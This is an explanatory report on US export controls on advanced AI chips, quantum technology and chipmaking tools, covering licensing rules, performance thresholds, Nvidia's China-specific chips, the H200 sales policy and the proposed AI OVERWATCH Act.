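# Export controls on advanced computing and quantum technologies, and their effect on AI safety research and US-China collaboration

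## How export controls work

An export control requires a government license before listed goods, software or technical knowledge can go to a foreign country or a foreign person. Governments have long used such controls to keep weapons and "dual-use" goods (civilian goods with military uses) from reaching particular recipients. In October 2022 the United States began using them to restrict China's access to supercomputers, chipmaking machines and the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips. It added quantum computers in 2024, and in November 2026 it extended the rules to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the US rules, which are set out in the Export Administration Regulations.

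Export controls are a main instrument of decoupling, the deliberate reduction of trade, investment and research ties between the US and Chinese technology sectors. People disagree about whether decoupling makes the world safer. Much of the disagreement concerns catastrophic risk, the risk that misuse, war or AI that escapes control causes harm on the scale of mass death or irreversible loss of human control. Supporters expect China to build dangerous systems more slowly if it has less computing power, which would give the United States more time to be careful. Opponents expect decoupling to push China into building its own supply and to cut the contacts through which the two countries might agree on limits. Testing either expectation requires knowing what the controls cover, which depends on the details of the law.

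### One shipment of servers

Suppose a company in Texas wants to sell 100 AI servers to a data-center operator in Shanghai. Each server holds eight H200s, chips that the American firm Nvidia designs for training and running AI models, for a total of 800. By default, the company may ship them, because American exporters need a license only where the regulations require one. Whether this sale needs a license depends on five kinds of facts listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 736*, the chapter on prohibited exports: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will use it for, and any supporting conduct, such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project.

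Export controls depend first on the item being exported. BIS gives each entry on its Commerce Control List a code, with advanced AI chips under 3A090 and computers built around them under 4A090. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The H200's TPP is easily high enough for the chip to be covered.

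China, Russia, Iran and North Korea belong to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters need a license to ship listed AI chips to any country in this group and to some other countries. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that in November 2026 BIS extended this requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States.

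The Texan company already needs a license, but the buyer or the use alone can also trigger the requirement. BIS may have blacklisted the buyer, or the chips may be for a weapons program, Chinese military intelligence or a supercomputer in China. Since November 2026, the requirement has also covered chips for a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from the embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The 800 chips in the example exceed that limit, and would also exceed it in Norway if a Shanghai firm rented them all. The requirement applies if the supplier knows of the use, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that knowledge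 includes awareness that the use is highly probable. If a data center refuses to identify its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt.

The company applies. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may all review the file, and under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications* officials must resolve it or refer it to the President within 90 calendar days. The outcome depends heavily on which review standard applies. A presumption of denial means refusal unless there is a strong reason otherwise, while case-by-case review means a decision on the application's merits. (For less sensitive destinations BIS has also used a presumption of approval.)

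Until January 2026, the Shanghai sale would have faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth to case-by-case review. The H200 and AMD's MI325X are both below these limits. The seller must certify that no American customer will wait longer because of the sale, and that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its US shipments. An independent American laboratory must test samples from the shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. The revision implemented President Trump's announcement of December 8, 2025, which allowed such sales in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government (Pillsbury, 2026).

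In this example, the presumption of denial would apply instead if the servers shipped from a factory in Taiwan rather than Texas, or if they went to the Shanghai company's subsidiary in Singapore. The review standard also affects how many companies apply. BIS expected the January change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval.

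### Blacklists, foreign factories and foreign researchers

The Entity List is a blacklist of foreign companies, institutes and universities that may not receive most US-origin items without a license. It began in February 1997 with buyers who might divert goods to programs for weapons of mass destruction. According to the *Entity List* page of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the grounds have since widened to activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. BIS added 140 names in December 2024 alone, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). A listed company can get around the list by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which covers any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. Stakes are combined, so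 a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 20% by another is covered, in an example from the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026). BIS suspended the rule that November after a trade deal with China, which reopened the gap. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs through January 10, 2027.

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or tools, such as a server shipped from Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* describes two ways for a foreign-made item to fall under the rule. Either the item is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or it is made in a plant whose essential equipment, including testing machines, is itself such a product. The item does not need to contain any American parts. Under a separate test, a foreign-made good bound for most destinations,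 including China, generally falls under US law if controlled US content exceeds 25% of its value. The direct product rule now applies worldwide to advanced AI chips, and the Bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the method to chipmaking tools.

An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If a professor in Boston shows controlled design documents to a Chinese citizen on a student visa, the law treats this as an export to China, called a deemed export. Discussing the technology with the student, or letting the student look at equipment that reveals it, also counts. The rule goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer who was born in Shanghai and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. It covers only technology and source code, not compiled programs.

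Most university science escapes deemed-export licensing through the fundamental research exclusion, which exempts research meant for open publication. The exclusion goes back to NSDD-189, a Reagan administration directive that is still in force. According to the legal-analysis site Mondaq, the directive kept the results of basic and applied research unrestricted as far as possible. The exclusion covers the results of research but not controlled technology brought in to conduct it. A laboratory also loses the exclusion if it accepts a sponsor's secrecy terms, or a ban on foreign participants, for proprietary or security reasons. Congress has been considering narrower versions, including a September 2025 bill that would deny federal money for fundamental research with a broad class of Chinese universities.

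### Why chips, and why quantum computers

In its second round of rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) justified controlling chips on the grounds that advanced chips train AI models that can improve weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons and surveillance, and that China seeks such models in order to surpass the United States and its allies militarily. An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute, the processing power that trains and runs a model. Officials focused on chips because they are easier to control than data, which costs almost nothing to copy, or algorithms, which spread through published papers and engineers who change jobs. Chips are physical objects that customs officers can stop and auditors can count, and only a handful of firms can design the best ones or manufacture them. A condition like the 50% cap on shipments to China works only for goods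 that can be counted.

The one serious American attempt to control models themselves at this level was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration published in January 2025. It combined worldwide chip licensing with a control on the weights (the trained parameters) of certain closed models. Industry objected at once. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports a complaint from Ned Finkle, an Nvidia vice president, that the rule would control technology already found in gaming PCs. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed the rule, including the weights control, in November 2026.

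Chips also have a weakness as a target for controls, because a customer can use one without possessing it. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, since the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. The November 2026 rule departs from that advice. Lawyers at WilmerHale doubt that BIS has the authority for all of the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). They have a decent argument, which is that BIS itself had backed a bill to grant such powers and Congress has not passed it.

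The case for controlling quantum computers rests more on what larger machines may do than on what current ones can. A quantum computer works with qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A large enough machine could factor the huge numbers that protect much of today's encrypted traffic. It could also simulate molecules and materials that ordinary computers handle poorly, some of which have military uses. Quantum sensors are a third concern. They are different devices, but they share some parts with quantum computers and require some of the same skills to build. They can measure gravity, magnetic fields and time precisely enough to help a submarine navigate without satellites, or to help an enemy find it. Much of the relevant expertise is in university laboratories, so deemed exports matter more for quantum technology than for mass-produced chips.

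### From Wassenaar to smaller coalitions

Before 2022, a government that wanted to add a technology to the control lists normally persuaded other governments first. For conventional arms and dual-use goods, governments negotiate through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an informal group of supplier states formed in 1996. Its members agree on a common list that applies to all destinations, and each enforces it through its own law. China applied to join in the 2000s, but its application stalled because members were concerned about its record on proliferation.

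Wassenaar works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can veto proposals. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta, writing for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI in 2026, call Russia's vetoes arguably the most significant problem facing the export control regimes. Several major proposals have failed at Wassenaar since 2022. Members continued to discuss controls there, and those on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing became part of national and European Union law instead. American interest has also dropped. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings.

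Consensus gave way to agreement among the few countries that make the technology in question. Advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, come mainly from Japan and the Netherlands, and US rules give both countries an incentive to adopt their own controls. BIS does not apply its usual 25% allowance for controlled American content to certain of these machines, so any such content brings a machine under US law if it is going to an advanced chip plant. The allowance applies again if the exporting country has put the machine on its own control list. BIS notes in a footnote that Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024.

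The best argument for imposing controls alone or in small groups is speed. When companies complained that they had no time to prepare for the October 2022 rule, BIS replied that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers acquire key tools and stockpile parts. A body that needs every member's consent cannot act that quickly, even without a Russian veto. Bromley and Maletta worry that controls aimed at one country, or traded away in tariff talks, look less like shared security rules and more like economic weapons, and give other states a reason to retaliate. China has done so since 2023 with its own controls on critical minerals.

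| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking tools |
| July 23, 2023 | Japan adds advanced lithography and other chipmaking equipment to its control list |
| October 17, 2023 | BIS covers weaker chips, more tools and more countries |
| September 2024 | BIS adds quantum computers and related equipment; the Netherlands lists more lithography machines |
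| December 2, 2024 | BIS tightens controls on chipmaking tools and on memory for AI chips, and adds 140 names to the Entity List |
| January 13, 2025 | BIS releases the AI Diffusion Rule on chips and closed model weights |
| January 16, 2025 | BIS publishes due-diligence procedures for chip foundries and packaging firms |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
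| September 30, 2025 | BIS publishes the Affiliates Rule, then suspends it from November 10 |
| December 8, 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell H200 chips to China for a 25% fee |
| January 15, 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review |
| November 9, 2026 | BIS extends the suspension of the Affiliates Rule through January 10, 2027 |
| November 16, 2026 | BIS releases the remote-access rule, adds five license countries and removes the AI Diffusion Rule |

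## Performance limits on AI chips

US export rules restrict AI chips whose performance exceeds numerical limits. The limits are public, so a company can design a chip that falls just below them. Nvidia did this after the first limits in October 2022 and again after the second set in October 2023. From 2025 the debate shifted from where to set the limits to whether American companies should be allowed to sell China chips that exceed them. The Trump administration allowed these sales, and by May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. Few of these have reached mainland China, largely because the Chinese government has held them back.

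### The 2022 test and the chips that passed it

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a license for China only if it had both a processing power score of at least 4,800, calculated in the same way as TPP, and an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. It matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that must keep exchanging intermediate results, and slow links leave chips idle while they wait for data.

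Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI models, was just over the first limit and exactly at the second. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it cut the links on its newer and much faster H100 from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result as the H800.

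The H800 ran AI calculations at the H100's full speed, more than three times the processing limit, and still needed no license. Programmers can make up for some of the lost link speed by overlapping calculation and communication, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek later did. The rule therefore reduced efficiency somewhat for Chinese buyers but did not keep the leading generation of chips from them.

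### The 2023 test, worked for two chips

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the interconnect limit, which made the A800 and H800 subject to licensing. Companies had complained that only a small group of specialists could follow the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed, but it simplified the calculation anyway. The new test uses TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. (Only silicon made with advanced transistors counts toward the area.)

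Multiplying by bit length stops a company from changing a chip's score by quoting a different precision. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and its TPP is about 15,830 either way. Without a limit on performance density, a company could sell small, efficient chips that each fall below the TPP limit, and the buyer could combine them into a powerful system. Low-density chips need more silicon for the same work, so combining them is expensive.

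The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368. The H20 and the H100 each have an area of about 814 square millimeters, which gives the H20 a performance density of about 2.9 and the H100 about 19.4. The rule set two levels of control. Chips at the stricter level faced a presumption of denial for China, while a company could ship chips at the lighter level if it notified BIS and BIS did not object.

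| Level of control | A data-center chip is covered if | H100 (TPP 15,830, density 19.4) | H20 (TPP 2,368, density 2.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | TPP is at least 4,800 | Covered | Not covered |
| Stricter | TPP is at least 1,600 and density at least 5.92 | Covered | Not covered: density too low |
| Lighter | TPP is from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | Already under stricter control | Not covered: TPP too low by 32 |
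| Lighter | TPP is at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Already under stricter control | Not covered: density too low |

The H20 escaped even the lighter level, with a TPP little more than 1% below the limit. If the chip had been smaller than 740 square millimeters, the same TPP would have given a density of 3.2 or more, and the last row of the table would have applied. Nvidia used the H100's silicon and switched off many of its processing units, which lowers TPP without changing the area. It adapted a gaming card in a similar way. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, and only the 4,800 limit applies to chips not meant for data centers, so Nvidia sold China a version with about 4,700.

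### What a slow chip with fast memory can do

TPP measures how fast a chip calculates, but not how fast it can fetch data, which depends on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory mounted beside the processor. The H20 has more of this memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes against 80) and reads it faster (about 4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350).

The speed at which a chip reads memory matters most during inference, when a finished model is answering questions. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. The H20, which Nvidia could sell freely, was faster at this task than the H100, which BIS had restricted. For a model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes in total, an H20 needs about 17.5 milliseconds to read the parameters once and an H100 about 21, so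 for a single user the H20 can write at most 57 tokens per second and the H100 at most 48. The calculation for each token takes less than half a millisecond even on the H20.

The comparison changes when a chip serves many people at once. The chip can read the parameters once and use them for everyone, but the calculation grows with each additional user. In this example, the H20 reaches its calculating limit at about 37 simultaneous users, while the H100 reaches its limit at about 300. Real systems fall between these extremes because the chip must also store and read each user's conversation separately, which favors fast memory when conversations are long. When training a model from scratch or processing a long document, calculation is the bottleneck, and the H100 is nearly seven times as fast.

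Reasoning models have made this gap in the test more important because they use more inference, writing out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Training them also relies partly on inference, since developers have the models generate many attempts at a problem. A limit on calculation alone probably restrained Chinese developers less in 2025 than BIS had expected in 2023.

### From blocking the H20 to selling the H200

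The Trump administration closed the gap in April 2025 without changing the published limits. In a letter to Nvidia, BIS required a license for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. BIS also required a license for AMD's MI308, another chip built for China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China*, Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion, and AMD estimated its possible losses at about $800 million.

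Three months later the administration reversed itself. Nvidia announced in July that officials had promised to approve H20 licenses, and AMD received a similar assurance. During trade talks in Geneva and London, US officials had insisted that the H20 was not up for discussion. Mackenzie Hawkins (2025) reported for Bloomberg in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then called the restriction "a negotiating chip" that his side had used in both rounds. The United States had wanted China to release more rare-earth minerals. Bromley and Maletta warned that this kind of bargaining would make export controls look like economic weapons.

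Joe Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Lawfare, 2026) describes how Chinese officials told companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns. Khawam thinks they more likely wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and press for a better chip. On December 8, 2025, President Trump offered the H200, which has the same processing performance as the H100 (a TPP of about 15,830) and 141 gigabytes of faster memory. Within eight months the administration had gone from blocking the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, to permitting a chip with nearly seven times that figure.

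The United States also takes a share of the money. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* notes that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had earlier agreed to hand over 15% of the revenue from AI chip sales in China. For the H200, the government instead collects its 25% fee as a tariff. The chips come from manufacturers in Taiwan, so the sellers first import them into the United States, pay the tariff and then export them to China. They use this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Khawam notes that critics still question the tariff's legality.

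### The January 2026 conditions

The rule that implemented the H200 decision (Federal Register, 2026) kept the 2023 test, and the H200 still needs a license. Case-by-case review is limited to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These ceilings are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X and well below those of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200.

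| Chip | TPP (approximate) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Review for a sale from the US to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,830 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The rule caps sales to China at 50% of US sales. Its introduction measures sales in shipments, while the binding text measures them in total TPP, counted from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States. The two measures are equivalent for a single chip model, since every unit has the same TPP. Counting from the first shipment raises the cap for older chips that have already sold well in the United States. Because the cap depends on US sales, a chip that nobody buys there would have a cap of zero, which removes the reason to build another H20 for this route.

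The laboratory that tests the chips must have no financial stake in the sale, and it chooses which chips from a batch to test. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time and for any reason. The testing is a fairly strong check because it happens before the chips leave the country and covers measurable properties.

The conditions on customers are weaker. The seller must describe the buyer's physical security and screening procedures, and list remote users connected to China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The chips may not be used for military, intelligence or weapons purposes. If the buyer rents out computing power, the seller must also verify that nobody will pass a model trained on the chips to a user not named in the license application. After delivery, compliance depends on what happens inside Chinese data centers. Khawam cites Janet Egan and James Sanders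 of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who found "significant verification challenges" because a buyer can redirect chips once they are in China.

### Approved, shipped and delivered

Licensing decisions are normally confidential, but on November 19, 2026, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish AI chip licensing records covering December 2025 to May 11, 2026. *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Vishal Mathur, 2026) gives the exact number approved as 879,868.

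The largest approvals went to China's big internet companies. Tencent could buy 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was approved for about the same number, and Alibaba for 75,000. The committee stressed that Alibaba and Tencent are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The criticism is fair for Tencent, which the Pentagon listed in January 2025, before either application. But RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), from a conservative outlet otherwise hostile to the sales, reports that Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD joined the list only in June 2026, after the records end. The list is also separate from BIS's Entity List. A more general reason to doubt the screening is that, according to the committee, every Nvidia and AMD application rated the risk of diversion as "low".

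In March 2026 Khawam wrote that the 50% cap would allow China to acquire nearly 900,000 "H200-equivalent" chips, roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. That was an estimate of the maximum the rule would permit, in units adjusted for performance. The similar November figure is the total number of Nvidia and AMD chips in approved licenses. The similarity is a coincidence, and neither figure measures deliveries.

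Deliveries were much smaller. The published records list no approved order as shipped by May 11. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS at the Commerce Department, told Congress that exports of the H200 had been "minimal", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Sales then picked up. In the quarter ending October 25, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, about 2% of its revenue. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Hopper is the whole family of chips that includes the H200, so the H200's share is unknown.

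Most of the H200s that left the United States seem to have stopped in Hong Kong. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report, cites two people who put the stockpile there at about 600,000. One source said that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in the preceding months. US export law has treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so it already counts these chips as exported to China.

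If the $2.4 billion covered all 600,000 chips, each would have sold for $4,000, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Nvidia must therefore have booked most of the stockpile's sales in other quarters or not booked them yet. RedState adds that Nvidia told investors it had made only a fraction of its authorized shipments, which is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips unless BIS approved many more after May. The evidence supports at most the conclusion that tens of thousands of H200s, out of several hundred thousand approved, reached mainland companies through official channels.

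On November 17, 2026, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. It gave no reason.

### Why Beijing held the chips back

Chinese companies want these chips. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to a source in the CNA report. Beijing was restricting supply despite this demand. When Washington announced the H200 decision, Beijing called emergency meetings and told the large technology companies to pause their orders. It later gave some of them conditional approval, reportedly requiring them to buy Chinese chips as well.

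According to a July 2026 report in the technology publication The Information, cited by CNA, companies could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but Chinese officials wanted them to use Chinese processors first for inference. Nvidia's advantage is largest in training, while inference is a big market in which weaker chips, such as Huawei's, can still sell and improve. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media that imports were a way "to catch up better".

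Some American analysts read the delays as bargaining. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the refusal to allow imports "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", given how short of computing power Chinese companies are. That reading was reasonable early in 2026, but it looks weaker after Beijing left hundreds of thousands of chips in storage for most of a year and did not get the more advanced ones. Barkha Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* that Nvidia asked for permission to sell Blackwell chips to China and the administration did not grant it.

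Meanwhile, buyers again turned to a product that complies with the export rules. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of more than $35 billion. They ordered over three times as many cards as there are chips in the published licenses, though each card is less powerful than an H200.

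### Should American companies sell to China?

Supporters of sales to China make two main arguments, one about money and one about dependence. The first is that China is a market worth tens of billions of dollars a year, and chipmakers that lose it will have less to spend on research. Nvidia's recent results give this little support. Its quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, with little of it from licensed sales to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, told investors that even the November 2026 rule on rented computing power would not reduce overall revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). As long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes, a chip sold to China mostly replaces one sold elsewhere. The argument would be stronger if demand fell.

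The argument about dependence is more serious. Huang and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, argue that controls create a protected market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. If Chinese developers instead build on Nvidia's chips and software, switching becomes costly, and the United States keeps leverage it can use later. Kessler defended the January rule on similar grounds, saying that H200 sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem".

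Chinese officials evidently believe that buying Nvidia's chips creates dependence, since that is why they ration them. But Nvidia cannot make China dependent if Beijing limits purchases and reserves part of the market for domestic chips. Washington made dependence even less likely in 2025 when it blocked the H20, then released it and described it as a bargaining tool, which gave Chinese planners good reason to expect another interruption. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that China had largely refused to accept H200s even before Nvidia stopped shipping them.

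Opponents of the sales worry first about military use. In a House Foreign Affairs Committee statement (2026), Mast argued that AI chips now affect what happens on battlefields and could shape decisions about nuclear weapons. Published records do not show that any licensed chip has reached the Chinese military, though so few have been delivered that there has been little opportunity. Opponents predict military use because large Chinese companies work with the armed forces and nobody outside China could tell if they shared the chips. McGuire concludes from the January rule that no policy can be both permissive and enforceable, and that the United States should sell China no AI chips.

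Their second concern is the American lead in AI. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, calls China's shortage of advanced chips the "central bottleneck" that keeps it from overtaking the United States. Chinese researchers have said similar things. At a summit in January 2026, Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, and named computing power as the main constraint. If chips are the bottleneck, selling China as many as the cap allows would ease it considerably, since Khawam's estimate of the cap is about twice China's expected domestic production.

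The American AI industry is divided along commercial lines. Chipmakers profit from sales to China, while AI developers compete with the Chinese companies that would use the chips. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has compared the exports to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Both he and Huang have commercial interests, but that does not make either of them wrong.

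Supporters of selling H200s to China predict that sales will slow Huawei down, while opponents predict that they will speed up Chinese AI. Neither prediction has been tested yet, because Beijing's import limits kept out the several hundred thousand H200s that would have shown which was right.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, days after Trump's announcement. The bill would treat advanced chips much like weapons, giving Congress a chance to block each sale. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on January 21, 2026, by 42 votes to 2, although the White House opposed it. The version from that day divides chips into two classes, according to Khawam.

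Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving a license to sell chips like the H200 to China or another country of concern. Congress could then pass a resolution to stop the sale, but this would almost never succeed because the president could veto it. Congress has had the same power over arms sales since the 1970s, and none of its roughly 300 attempts has ultimately blocked one. Disclosure would probably have a larger effect. Mast had to invoke a special power to publish licenses that were at least six months old, whereas the committees would learn of each license before it was approved.

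The department would have to refuse every application for chips more powerful than the H200, including Nvidia's best Blackwell chips. This would turn current policy into law, and a president could no longer offer Blackwell chips in a trade negotiation. The department would also have to refuse applications for any chip that first goes on sale after January 1, 2026, and reaches the processing limits for the H200's class. Khawam explains that this clause is meant to stop companies from designing new chips to fit just under the upper limit, as Nvidia did with the H20. The clause would not end the practice entirely, since a designer could still aim below the lower limit.

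The January version would also cancel existing licenses for these chips and bar new ones until the administration sends Congress a strategy for keeping the American lead in AI.

The bill's prospects improved sharply in November 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang then acknowledged an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and that lawmakers from both parties demanded stricter controls. China's Foreign Ministry called the espionage allegation unfounded, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). The White House has not endorsed the bill but has contributed provisions against Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centers.

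On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the act in the annual defense bill. Maggie Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that his was the last approval the sponsors needed. She describes the Blackwell ban as lasting at least 18 months, compared with two years in the January version. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century but has not yet voted on this one. In 2025, negotiators removed an earlier chip measure from that year's defense bill at the same stage, after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House.

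## Chipmaking tools and memory

Limits on AI chip sales would matter little if China could make equally good chips in large numbers. So since October 2022 the United States has also restricted China's access to the machines, software and memory needed to make them. Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will probably produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory. But the restrictions have pushed Chinese companies to buy from each other, and critics say this will make China self-sufficient sooner.

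### The steps that a few firms dominate

A chip factory builds circuits on a silicon wafer layer by layer. A deposition tool adds a thin film of material, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it with light, and an etching tool removes the film where the pattern calls for it. Finer patterns allow more transistors on a chip.

The best lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Omroep Brabant, the broadcaster for ASML's region, reports in *Wat is de Match Act en waarom maakt ASML zich zorgen* that US pressure has already closed the Chinese market to these machines. Chinese factories rely on older immersion machines, which use 193-nanometer light. To print details too fine for a single pass, a factory splits one layer's pattern into several and prints them in turn. Each extra pass takes machine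 time and adds a chance of error.

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes its 7-nanometer chips this way (the number names a generation of chips, not a measured size). According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, SMIC uses immersion machines from ASML and Japan's Nikon, and China has no equivalent of its own for volume production. Chinese companies are much closer to matching foreign tools in deposition and etching. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, their tools are at or near the level that advanced chips require, though perhaps slower and not yet available in sufficient numbers.

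| Step | Main foreign suppliers | US rules for China | Dutch and Japanese rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | License required | The Netherlands does not allow sales to China |
| Immersion lithography | ASML, Nikon | License required for advanced models and advanced plants | Licenses required for advanced models, but servicing allowed |
| Deposition and etching | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | License required for listed tools; US firms may not service tools in advanced plants | Licenses required for some tools, but servicing allowed |
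| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | License required for some software and for listed buyers | Little effect, since the leading suppliers are mainly American |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | License required since December 2024 | Little effect, since the suppliers are Korean and American |

Export rules differ somewhat between countries. Memory makers and chip packagers etch deep vertical channels through silicon to connect stacked chips. The research institute Epoch AI finds that US rules restrict Lam's tools for this job, while Japan's Tokyo Electron can still sell its own to China.

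### The December 2024 rule

By late 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had found that Chinese companies were still buying foreign chipmaking tools that depended on American technology. It responded on December 2 with two foreign direct product rules. One covers certain advanced tools going to China or another embargoed country. The other covers a wider range of tools and parts, but only for companies that BIS marks with "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. BIS gave this mark to some of the 140 entities it added that day and to some companies already on the list.

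Both rules can cover machines made outside the United States. Suppose a South Korean company designs and builds an etching machine without American parts or technology, but its control chip was made in a factory that used an American tool. If the machine is of a listed type, that chip alone brings it under US law. BIS tells exporters to presume that any chip came from a factory with American tools. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that this test covers almost every chipmaking machine in the world, including Chinese ones.

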